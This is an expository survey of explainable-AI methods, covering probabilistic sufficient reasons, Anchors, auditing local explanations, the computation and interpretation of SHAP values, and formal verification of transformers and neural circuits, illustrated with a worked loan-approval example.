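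It may also take an enormous number of samples to tell whether a set's true probability is above or below δ when the two are almost equal. Subercaseaux and colleagues make such near-ties unlikely by picking the threshold at random from a narrow range around δ. They argue that a rejected bank customer won't mind whether an explanation holds for 95 percent of similar applicants or for 94.9997 percent. For weighted sums with uniform features, their method finds a smallest reason for the chosen threshold in polynomial time, with high probability, but this can still be slow. For 500 features, a range of ±0.1 and a 1 percent chance of failure, their formula gives more than 100 million samples at each step.

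### How Anchors searches

Anchors is the best-known method of this kind and appeared before most of the theory. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a rule that holds for the input and has a precision of at least 0.95. Precision is the probability used to define a δ-sufficient reason. The method can only estimate precision, so it is designed to give 95 percent confidence that the rule meets the threshold. Among the rules that pass, it favors the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of inputs the rule applies to.

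The search starts with an empty rule and adds conditions:

1. Extend each current rule by one more true fact about the input, which gives a set of candidates.
2. Sample from the candidates to find the most precise ones, and keep the best ten.
3. Sample further from each of these until its precision is clearly above or clearly below 0.95.
4. Record the passing rule with the greatest coverage, and go on extending only rules that could still beat it.

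For applicant A, income is the best single condition, with a precision of 7/8. That is below the threshold of 0.95, so the search adds payment history, which raises the precision to 1. With a threshold of 0.85, the search could have stopped at income, a condition the deletion algorithm missed.

Giving every candidate 738 samples would waste most of them on hopeless rules. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, used Hoeffding's inequality to decide when one condition was clearly better than the others. Anchors uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm designed for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It keeps a confidence interval for each candidate. In each round, it draws one sample for the candidate with the highest estimate and one for the other candidate with the highest upper limit, until the two are far enough apart. Anchors took between a few seconds and a few minutes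 per explanation, and *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing and adapting earlier rules. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default Anchors code for text departs from the published definition by looking for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues checked the rules on new data, using three kinds of model on each of three datasets. Average precision was between 93.4 and 99.7 percent, so the rules roughly met their guarantees. Coverage varied much more. An average rule applied to 28.6 percent of loans in the best case, but to only 1.1 percent of released prisoners for a neural network. Rules also get longer near the decision boundary. One model predicted with 57 percent confidence that a man earned more than $50,000, and the anchor for this prediction needed nine of his twelve features.

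In a study, 26 students predicted an income model's decisions, answering only when they felt confident. Those who had seen one anchor answered 43 percent of the questions with 100 percent accuracy, while those who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89 percent with 68 percent accuracy. Anchors helped mainly by showing students where the explanation stopped applying.

### What the probability depends on

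The 87.5 percent for inadequate income assumes fair coin tosses. Other populations give very different figures under the same rule:

| How history, debt and employment vary among applicants with inadequate income | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Each is good half the time, independently | 87.5% |
| Each is good 90 percent of the time, independently | 27.1% |
| Each is good half the time, and all three are always good or bad together | 50% |
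| Each is good half the time, but all three are never good together | 100% |

In three of the four rows, each fact on its own is good half the time. A program that draws every feature independently would report 87.5 percent for all three rows, which is wrong for two of them. More samples wouldn't fix this, because Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the error from drawing too few samples, not the error from sampling the wrong population.

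For tabular data, Anchors fixes the features in the rule and takes all the others from a single row of real data. This preserves the relationships among the free features, but they may not fit the fixed ones. If the rule fixes income, for example, the debts may come from someone with a very different income and make little sense next to the fixed value. For images, the method keeps part of the picture and superimposes another image on the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues show a beagle's head in several scenes, including one underwater, and call the images bizarre.

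Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, tested how much this matters. They trained a statistical model of handwritten 3s and 5s and used it to fill in the free pixels with plausible values. Anchors meant to hold with probability 0.95 held with an average probability of only 0.66. The researchers' own method, which searches for explanations under the learned distribution, reached 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten. On census data about income, which had 11 features, anchors reached 0.98, so the guarantee held under the learned distribution there but failed on the images. These figures depend on the learned model being accurate, and the comparison favors the researchers' method because it used that model to choose its explanations.

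Probabilistic reasons can also contradict each other. With fair coin tosses, adequate income leads to approval with probability 3/4, and a poor payment history leads to refusal with probability 3/4. Both rules apply to an applicant with adequate income and a poor history, whereas two absolute reasons for different decisions can never apply to the same applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that anchors may conflict, but consider this unlikely at high precision and suggest raising the precision threshold if it happens.

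Even with the right distribution, a high probability may hide the exception that matters most to the person affected. Among applicants with inadequate income, only those with low debt, long employment and a clean payment history get the loan. Applicant A already has low debt and long employment, so A could qualify by paying bills on time. A lender that reports income as the reason, with a probability of 87.5 percent, is right about applicants in general but leaves out A's most useful option. The probability depends on how many inputs are exceptions, regardless of how similar they are to A.

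### Why reasons about everyone are easier to compute

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues show that much of the difficulty disappears if the explanation covers the model's behavior in general. A global δ-sufficient reason is a set S for which the probability in the earlier definition, averaged over all inputs x, is at least δ:

> average over x of Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z = x on S ) ≥ δ

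Put another way, the average is the chance that two random applicants who share the same values for S get the same decision. For the lender, with all 16 applicants equally likely, it behaves differently from the local probability for applicant A:

| Fixed features | Local: probability that A's refusal stands | Global: average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 0.508 |
| I | 0.875 | 0.703 |
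| I, D | 0.750 | 0.781 |
| I, D, L | 0.500 | 0.813 |
| I, H, D, L | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Fixing another feature never lowers the global value, because it splits each group of matching applicants into smaller groups within which decisions agree, on average, at least as often. One applicant's group may become more mixed, as A's does, but others become more uniform, which offsets the loss. Deletion therefore works again and returns a subset-minimal global reason.

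Bassan and colleagues define the average over a fixed dataset, so the algorithm only has to run the model on every row and compare the results to compute it. The whole procedure then takes polynomial time for any model that is fast to run, including neural networks and tree ensembles. Finding a subset-minimal local reason over the same dataset remains NP-hard for both kinds of model.

Monotonicity is not enough to find a smallest reason, because a program still has to choose among many combinations of features. A natural shortcut is the greedy algorithm, which starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the feature that raises the value most. It can give a poor result if a feature's contribution changes unpredictably as the set grows. If the features are independent, the global value is supermodular, which means that a feature's contribution can grow as others are added but can never shrink.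 For example, payment history raises the lender's global value by 0.070 if added first and by 0.188 if added last. A feature's early gain is therefore a minimum for its later gain, which lets Bassan and colleagues prove a limit on how much larger than necessary the greedy result is. The limit depends on how much the contributions grow between being added first and being added last.

Local values have no such regularity, since a feature may lower the probability at one step and raise it at the next. Unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a local reason within any bounded factor of the smallest, even if the dataset has only one row. For global contrastive reasons, a feature's contribution can only shrink as the set grows, and the greedy algorithm has an even better guarantee, whose factor grows as the logarithm of the number of rows.

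The approximation results require independent features, which real loan records rarely have. The result for subset-minimal reasons does not require independence, but it covers only the rows in the dataset, and a new applicant may not resemble any of them.

A global reason also does not necessarily explain why a particular applicant was rejected. Payment history and debt carry the same weight in the lender's rule, so {I, H} and {I, D} have exactly the same global value, 0.781. For A, {I, H} guarantees the refusal, while {I, D} includes the low debt, which counts in A's favor. A regulator who wants to know which facts the lender relies on could accept either pair, but A needs to know that the problem is the payment history.

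### What an outside auditor can establish

All these checks require running the model on chosen inputs. Rejected applicants usually can't do this, and a company may have reasons to present its decisions favorably. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask what outsiders could find out by pooling their letters. Their auditor receives data on n people drawn at random, along with the model's decision and the company's explanation for each, but can't submit invented applicants.

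For the audit, an explanation consists of a region around the person and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model inside that region. An anchor's region contains everyone who meets its conditions, and its rule gives them all the same decision. SHAP scores don't fit this format because they don't define a region. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor chooses a tolerance γ and tries to estimate how many of the company's explanations have a local loss of γ or more.

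To test an explanation, the auditor needs data on other people in the same region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, the amount of data required grows roughly as 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that their auditing method succeeds with about that much data, up to factors that depend on the desired accuracy. They also prove that, for any auditor with substantially less data, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't help, because in their construction the auditor can't learn anything about whether the explanations are accurate from a handful of people per region.

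Suppose the auditor uses Hoeffding's inequality to set the sample size and needs 738 people who meet the conditions of one anchor. If the anchor covers 28.6 percent of loans, about 2,600 records are enough. If it covers 1.1 percent of released prisoners, the auditor needs about 67,000. An explanation that fixes 20 independent, evenly split yes-or-no features covers about one person in a million, so the auditor would need more than 770 million records.

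Explanations of complex models may have to cover tiny regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data that lies on three nested spheres in d dimensions, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. They consider explanations that approximate the model by a straight boundary inside a ball, as many gradient-based methods implicitly do. For any point on the outer sphere, such an explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data. In 20 dimensions, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

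They conclude that anchors on tables with few features can be useful and auditable, but that applicants or campaign groups who see only decisions and explanations can't verify explanations of high-dimensional models. An auditor would need more access to the model. If the auditor could run it on invented inputs, they could check a δ-sufficient reason by fixing the stated features and generating the 738 cases directly, however rare such cases are in real life. The result would then depend on how the auditor filled in the other features.

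Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that a company can pass such an audit and still mislead people. A lender that wanted to hide how heavily it weighs income could give every applicant like B the sufficient reason {H, D}, which leaves income out. The lender would pass any such audit because each explanation would be true.

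## Shapley values: exact, estimated and disputed

SHAP scores how much each feature contributed to a model's output, whereas a sufficient reason only lists features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as players who jointly earn the output as a payoff, and uses the Shapley value to divide it among them.

The calculation needs a value function v, which is a rule for what the output counts as when only the features in a set S are known. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

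> φᵢ = sum, over all sets S without i, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the features in S come first and i comes next. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in v when feature i becomes known, if the features are revealed in a random order.

For applicant A, let v(S) be the probability of refusal when the features in S have A's values and each of the others is a fair coin toss. This is the same probability that we used for δ-sufficient reasons. The calculation for income looks like this:

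| Already known | Refusal, income unknown | Refusal, income known | Change | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5625 | 0.875 | 0.3125 | 1/4 |
| H | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/12 |
| D | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1/12 |
| L | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/12 |
| H, D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/12 |
| H, L | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/12 |
| D, L | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/12 |
| H, D, L | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/4 |

Multiplying each change by its share of orders and adding the results gives income a score of 0.359. Payment history gets 0.276, debt −0.141 and employment −0.057. The last two are negative because low debt and long employment make refusal less likely. The scores add up to 7/16, the difference between A's certain refusal and a random applicant's 9/16 probability of refusal.

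Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values combine three properties. The scores account for the whole output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes in a way that never reduces that feature's contribution. The proof takes the value function as given, so a different value function leads to different scores that are unique in the same sense.

Computing Applicant A's scores meant evaluating only 16 sets of features. With 30 features there are 2³⁰ sets, or about 1.07 billion. A program that evaluated a million sets per second would need 18 minutes for 30 features and more than 36,000 years for 60.

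### Exact scores for trees

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, found a much shorter calculation for trees, called TreeSHAP. In one of their examples, a tree gives patients with both a fever and a cough a disease risk of 80, and everyone else 0. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20. A patient with both symptoms is 60 points above that average, and the scores have to divide those 60 points between fever and cough.

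TreeSHAP works through the tree one leaf at a time:

1. It lists the features on the path to the leaf. No other feature affects whether an input arrives there.
2. It gives each of these features a factor. A known feature counts as 1 if it agrees with the path and 0 if it doesn't. An unknown feature counts as the share of training cases that took that branch, which is one half here. The leaf with a risk of 80 therefore contributes 80 × ½ × ½ = 20 when nothing is known, 40 when one symptom is known, and 80 when both are.
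3. It averages each feature's effect over all orders. Fever adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it scores 30, and so does cough.
4. It adds up the results for all leaves and all trees. This is valid because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values.

A path of depth D involves at most D features, however many the model has. These features can form up to 2^D sets, but the weights in the formula depend only on the size of each set, so TreeSHAP keeps one running total per size and updates it at each branching point. For a model with n features and T trees of at most L leaves each, the computation grows as TLD² instead of TL2ⁿ. Lundberg and colleagues explained one prediction from a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds.

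An older method, by Ando Saabas, follows the patient's path through the tree and credits each feature with the change in average risk at the branch that tests it. It gives fever 20 points and cough 40 only because the tree tests fever first. In a second model that adds 10 points of risk for a cough, the tree tests cough first, and cough's credit falls to 25 although the symptom now matters more. Cough's SHAP score rises from 30 to 35. When the researchers asked 34 people to divide the original 60 points, the most common answer was an even split.

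TreeSHAP's running totals can cause rounding errors in deep trees. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) replace the totals with a different average. Suppose every other feature is known with probability p. Fever then adds 20 + 20p points, and the average of this over all p from 0 to 1 is again 30. For longer paths the expression is a more complicated polynomial, but they found that evaluating it at eight values of p is enough to match the precision of the software's output. Their method stayed accurate on trees deeper than 32 levels, where TreeSHAP's scores stop adding up correctly. With 10,000 trees that classify pictures of clothing from 784 pixels, it explained 1,000 pictures in 5.6 seconds, while TreeSHAP took 51.8 seconds.

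TreeSHAP takes longer on very large ensembles. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compares its method with TreeSHAP on text classifiers with up to 181,000 leaves and depths of up to 100, and reports that TreeSHAP took between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per text. Even so, Shapley values for large ensembles take far less computation than sufficient reasons, because an exact solver has to rule out every counterexample, while TreeSHAP only has to compute averages.

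### Estimating scores by sampling

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact methods for several other kinds of model, including linear models and Gaussian processes. Practitioners estimate the scores for models that lack the structure these methods rely on, and for any model that a program can run but not inspect.

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values directly from their definition. A program puts the features in a random order, reveals them one at a time and records how much each one changes the value. It then averages these changes over many orders. For applicant A, income's contribution varies between 0.25 and 0.5 across orders, with a standard deviation of 0.106. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of orders, so it is about 0.011 after 100 orders and 0.001 after 10,000.

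KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses each set of features to estimate all the scores at once. It finds the scores that, when summed over the features in each set S, best match v(S) − v(∅) across many sets, and it requires an exact match for the full set. If the fit includes every set and weights them suitably, the best-fitting scores are exactly the Shapley values. With four features, each set of one or three has a weight of 1/4 and each set of two has a weight of 1/8. KernelSHAP saves time by using a random sample of the sets, so its scores are estimates.

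KernelSHAP mostly samples very small and very large sets of features. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) samples every set size equally often and proves that, for n features, a number of sets roughly proportional to n log n is enough for a bounded error. The bound is weaker for models whose features interact strongly, because a sum of separate feature scores then fits the value function poorly.

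With ten sampled sets per feature, Leverage SHAP's typical error on census income data was about 6 percent of the overall size of the scores, compared with 10 percent for the optimized KernelSHAP in the SHAP library and 24 percent for a basic version. Much of the gap between the basic and improved methods comes from evaluating each sampled set together with the set of all the features it leaves out.

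Newer work gives explicit sample sizes. According to *Adalina* (2026), an unbiased version of KernelSHAP keeps the total error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if it evaluates

> 8 n log n × log(2/δ) / ε² sets,

for outputs between 0 and 1. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. For 30 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 300,000 sets, a tiny fraction of the 1.07 billion needed for exact scores. But an error of 0.1 could reverse the sign of applicant A's employment score or change the order of income and payment history. For ε = 0.01, the number rises to 30 million. The new estimator that *Adalina* introduces removes the factor log n from the growth rate.

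Regression methods such as KernelSHAP have a second source of error because they fit the scores to a random sample of sets. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) proves that this error becomes negligible once the number of sampled sets exceeds some multiple of n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP, or n log² n for Leverage SHAP.

Another approach fits a simpler model to the value function, computes that model's Shapley values exactly and uses sampling to correct for the difference between the model and the function. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), a tree-based version could have an error several orders of magnitude lower than that of Leverage SHAP. The benefit depended on having enough samples and on how well the trees fitted the value function.

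All these bounds are on the number of evaluations of v(S), and one evaluation may require many runs of the model. If v(S) is an average over 100 other applicants, evaluating it for 300,000 sets takes 30 million runs. Like Hoeffding's inequality, the bounds can't show whether those 100 applicants were a sensible choice.

### What an unknown feature counts as

Most value functions fill in the unknown features and run the model, but they fill them in differently. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare three versions:

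- **Baseline:** the unknown values come from one reference input.
- **Marginal**, also called interventional: they come from inputs drawn at random, whatever the known values are.
- **Conditional:** they come only from inputs that share the known values.

The choice of reference input can change the explanation completely. If the reference is an applicant who is satisfactory in every respect, applicant A's income and payment history score 0.5 each, while debt and employment score 0. If the reference is applicant B, all four score 0, because the model also refuses B and every mixture of A's and B's values.

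The marginal and conditional versions agree if the features are independent. Suppose that a lender's model uses only income, but every applicant's postcode reveals whether their income is adequate. Half of all applicants have inadequate incomes and are refused. For one of them, the marginal version gives income 0.5 and postcode 0. The conditional version gives each 0.25, because the postcode alone is enough to predict the refusal. The marginal scores are better for finding out which inputs the model uses, and the conditional scores for finding out which facts predict its decisions. However, computing the marginal scores requires running the model on combinations of income and postcode that never occur.

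Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but suggested assuming that features are independent to make the computation easier, so KernelSHAP usually computes marginal scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that TreeSHAP offers two options. One computes marginal scores over a reference dataset. The other, called path-dependent, uses the share of training cases that took each branch, as in the fever example. The two options give different scores when features are correlated.

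Wettenstein and colleagues describe the path-dependent option as the most widely used in practice, even though it can give different scores for trees that always produce the same output. To see how, suppose that 40 percent of patients have both fever and a cough, 40 percent have neither, and 10 percent have each symptom alone. The risk is still 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. For a patient with both, the scores are:

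| Method | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests fever first | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests cough first | 12 | 36 |
| Marginal | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional | 24 | 24 |

Of patients with a cough, 80 percent also have a fever. When only the cough is known, the tree that tests fever first still uses the overall fever rate of 50 percent, because it has not yet reached the cough question. A doctor who saw only one tree's scores could conclude that fever mattered three times as much as cough, although the two symptoms have identical roles in the model and the data.

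### Which models allow exact scores

The value function also affects how hard the scores are to compute. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck et al., 2021) proved that, for independent features, a fast method for computing the scores exists exactly when there is a fast method for computing the model's average output. It is easy to get the average from the scores, because they add up to the difference between the actual output and the average.

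For the other direction, suppose a program fixes each feature at its actual value with some probability and otherwise draws it at random. The average output then mixes the results for sets of fixed features of all sizes. Repeating the calculation with n + 1 different probabilities gives enough equations to solve for the total for each size, and the Shapley formula uses only these totals.

Average outputs are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add up their trees' scores. Computing them is #P-hard even for logistic regression if the output is a probability. It is at least as hard for neural networks with sigmoid units, since one such unit is a logistic regression. A lender using logistic regression can avoid the problem by explaining the log-odds instead, because these are a weighted sum of the features.

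Conditional scores become hard to compute once the features depend on each other. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this even for a model that just outputs one of its features, with the training data as the distribution. Therefore, no polynomial-time correction could make TreeSHAP return exact conditional scores for every dataset, unless the hardest counting problems can be solved in polynomial time.

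Marzouk and colleagues extended the analysis to the other versions. The table combines both groups' results for scores computed over a dataset. "Hard" means no polynomial-time method exists unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly.

| Model and output | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
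| Tree ensemble, summed score | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Tree ensemble, class chosen by vote | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | hard | hard | hard |

The third and fourth rows can apply to the same boosted trees. A program can explain the summed score one tree at a time, but the final class depends on whether the total crosses a threshold, so the trees can't be treated separately. A lender can therefore explain an applicant's score quickly but may be unable to compute exact Shapley values for the refusal itself.

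The hardness proof for voting resembles the one for sufficient reasons in random forests, with one small tree for each of m conditions. Here a tree votes yes only if its condition holds and an extra feature, the switch, is on. Another m − 1 trees always vote no, so the ensemble outputs yes only if every condition holds. The actual input has every feature on and the reference input has every feature off, so each set of known features corresponds to one assignment of values to the variables. The switch has a positive score exactly when at least one assignment satisfies all the conditions. Computing this one baseline score would therefore determine whether such an assignment exists, a problem that is NP-hard in general.

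Marzouk and colleagues show that computing Shapley values for neural networks is hard even with the simplest value function, which requires only one run of the model per set. Their proof uses a weighted vote, in which each player has a certain number of votes and a proposal needs a quota to pass. Deciding whether a player can never affect the result is coNP-complete, and a small network can approximate the vote closely enough that the player's baseline score shows whether this is the case.

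Some restricted networks are easier. In binarized networks, every weight and every unit's output is either −1 or +1. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, converted such networks into tensor trains, chains of small multiplication tables that a program can combine step by step. They then asked which aspects of a network's size make marginal scores hard to compute:

- Limiting the depth doesn't help, because the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.
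- Limiting the width, the number of units per layer, allows a polynomial-time method, although the power in the polynomial can grow with the width.
- Limiting both the width and the number of active inputs that a unit needs before it switches on gives a better result. The work then grows as R^W times a polynomial in the other quantities, where W is the width and R is the limit on active inputs.

If R is 5, the factor R^W is about 10 million for a width of 10 and 95 trillion for a width of 20, so the result helps with deep, narrow networks but not with the wide networks usually used to classify images.

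### Correct numbers with a disputed meaning

A reader can draw a false conclusion from an exactly computed Shapley value, because exact computation guarantees only that the number fits its definition. Proofs about sufficient reasons also depend on a definition, but that definition is a direct claim about what the model will do.

Huang and Marques-Silva made this objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They count a feature as relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason. Applicant A has only one such reason, {I, H}, so debt and employment are irrelevant to the refusal, yet their Shapley values are −0.141 and −0.057. A non-zero value therefore does not mean that a feature helped explain the refusal.

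They also object that a relevant feature can score zero while an irrelevant one does not. Suppose a lender adds 1 percentage point to the interest rate of anyone with a guarantor. Without a guarantor, the surcharge is 0 for a clean payment history and 4 points for a poor one. A customer with a guarantor and a clean history pays 1 point. Having a guarantor is enough to determine this, so the history is irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average surcharge is 1.5 points. Learning about the guarantor first lowers the expected surcharge from 1.5 to 1, but learning about it second raises it from 0.5 to 1. These two effects cancel, so the guarantor scores 0, while the history scores −0.5.

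Defenders of SHAP can reply that the scores are meant to measure how far each fact moves the expected output up or down, not to show which features guarantee a decision. A's low debt does move it away from refusal. A's sufficient reason leaves this out, but it is useful to know because an adequate income will bring approval only if A keeps the debt low.

This defense works well for applicant A, whose negative scores have a natural interpretation. It works less well for the guarantor, because few customers would understand a score of 0 as two opposite effects canceling out. The defense therefore requires lenders to explain what the scores measure and readers to remember that explanation.

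Other researchers have tried to repair the scores. Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but set v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient reason and to 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always score zero, and applicant A's income and payment history get 0.5 each. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, instead score each feature by the share of subset-minimal sufficient reasons that contain it. Applicant B, who has four such reasons, shows how the approaches differ:

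| Score for applicant B | Income | History | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the refusal probability | 0.193 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Shapley value of sufficiency | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Share of minimal sufficient reasons | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

All three rank the features in the same order here, but in different proportions. Income counts for more than seven times as much as employment in the first row, five times as much in the second and three times as much in the third. The repairs also bring back the heavy computation of formal proofs. Yu and colleagues' score requires a list of all the minimal reasons, however many there are, or an estimate based on some of them. A program can estimate the Shapley value of sufficiency by drawing random orders and using binary search on each one, which takes about ten verifier queries per order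 with 1,024 pixels.

People can't tell from any of these scores what would happen if a feature changed. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) proves that marginal SHAP scores split every interaction equally among the features involved. In the original fever example, each symptom's 30 points consist of 20 for its own effect and half of a 20-point interaction. A second model could start at −40 and add 60 points for each symptom, with no interaction. Its average output is also 20, and it also gives this patient 80, with 30 points for each symptom. But if the fever went away, the first model's output would fall to 0 and the second's to 20.

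Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of ambiguity in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It covers methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the actual and average outputs, and for which the scores of a sum of models are the sums of their scores. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class, such as neural networks, these scores can be no better than random guessing for deciding how the output responds to small changes in a feature. In the worst case, any test based on the scores is at least as likely to raise a false alarm when there is no effect as to detect a real one.

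A model with one feature shows why. If the predicted risk for a 40-year-old is 0.8 and the average over all ages is 0.5, age scores 0.3 whether the risk rises or falls with age around 40. The theorem does not apply to model classes too simple for such reversals. In the small lender's rule, a good fact can never hurt an applicant, so the sign of each score is reliable when the features are independent.

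These problems arise even when everyone is honest, but a dishonest company can also make perturbation-based explainers, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, produce harmless reasons for its decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know about the model, then testing that directly. For example, a lender can find out whether a slightly higher income would reverse a refusal by running the model again with that income.

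## Language models and proofs about internal mechanisms

A language model takes in text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It generates an answer by adding each predicted token to the text and predicting again. It is easy to change a word in a prompt and see how the answer changes, but proving what would happen for every possible change is much harder than it is for models that take tables or images as input.

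The proofs for images let each free pixel vary by a small amount ε. Tokens are discrete, so a proof about text has to specify which tokens may replace the original ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten free positions allow about 10⁴⁷ different texts, most of them gibberish. A proof also requires a definition of "the same decision", because two answers can mean the same thing without sharing a word. Researchers usually avoid this problem by considering only the next token, or only the choice between two candidate tokens.

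Language models are transformers, networks in which tokens exchange information through a step called attention. For each token, the network computes scores for the tokens it can draw on and turns them into weights that add up to 1:

> weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

This function is called softmax. The network then takes a weighted average of values attached to the tokens. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and 2, and each score can range from 0 to 1. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A verifier that bounds the weights separately gets a minimum average of 0.27 × 1 + 0.27 × 2 = 0.81, although no weighted average of 1 and 2 can be below 1. The true minimum is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 2 = 1.27.

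*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute this minimum exactly for any given score ranges. The minimum can be reached with every score at one end of its range and the high scores on the tokens with the lowest values, so only K + 1 cases need checking instead of 2^K. On a small model that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the method raised the share of correctly classified images with a proved decision from 20 to 78 percent at ε = 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. In tests on artificial attention problems, the share with a proved decision fell from 18 percent with 4 tokens to 0.7 percent with 16, and to zero with 32 or more. The bound is the best possible from score ranges alone, so a tighter one requires information about how the scores vary together.

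Language models can also be much larger. The largest network that De Palma and colleagues explained has 17 million parameters (learned numbers such as weights), while a language model may have 685 billion, about 40,000 times as many.

### Circuits and how hard they are to find

Many researchers study a model's internal mechanisms instead of its inputs. They look for circuits, sets of components and connections that supposedly carry out a particular task. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, *MechRL* (2026) counts 144 attention heads, each performing its own attention calculation, and 12 layers of simpler units.

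Researchers test a circuit by patching, which means replacing the values of everything outside it with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. The circuit is faithful if the model's prediction hardly changes. A faithful circuit is therefore like a sufficient reason made of the model's components instead of its input features.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard such searches are in networks made only of layers of simple units. Transformers contain such layers, so the results also matter for neuron-by-neuron searches of transformers. In the table, a sufficient circuit is one that gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are set to zero.

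| Task | Known inputs | All inputs | Close approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete | ruled out |
| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard | ruled out |
| Find at most k neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard | ruled out |
| Check that the output survives the loss of any k neurons from a given group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | open |
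| Find a sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be necessary | polynomial | open | not applicable |

Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, or get as close to it in percentage terms as the user likes. Allowing the algorithm to use randomness or to fail on a few inputs doesn't help. Keeping the network shallow or asking only for small circuits doesn't help either.

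The last task in the table is easy because the whole network works and the empty one doesn't. If a program removes neurons in a fixed order, the output must become wrong at some point, and binary search can find one such point in ten tests for 1,024 neurons. The circuit that remained just before that point fails without the neuron removed there, but any of its other neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular search programs, which remove one component at a time, are suited to this easier task. That would explain why the circuits these programs find often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

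### Circuits with proofs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to find circuits that stay faithful over a whole perturbation domain. They join the full network to a copy that contains only the circuit and feed both the same input. The verifier tries to prove that the two scores for the correct class never differ by more than a chosen tolerance, for any input within ε of three sample images. If the proof succeeds with a component removed from the circuit, they leave that component out.

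The researchers compared this method with the same search using only the sample images themselves. They tested both on four vision networks, the last of which guides a taxiing aircraft:

| Network | Components | Circuit size, samples only | Faithful throughout the domain | Circuit size, with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
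| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

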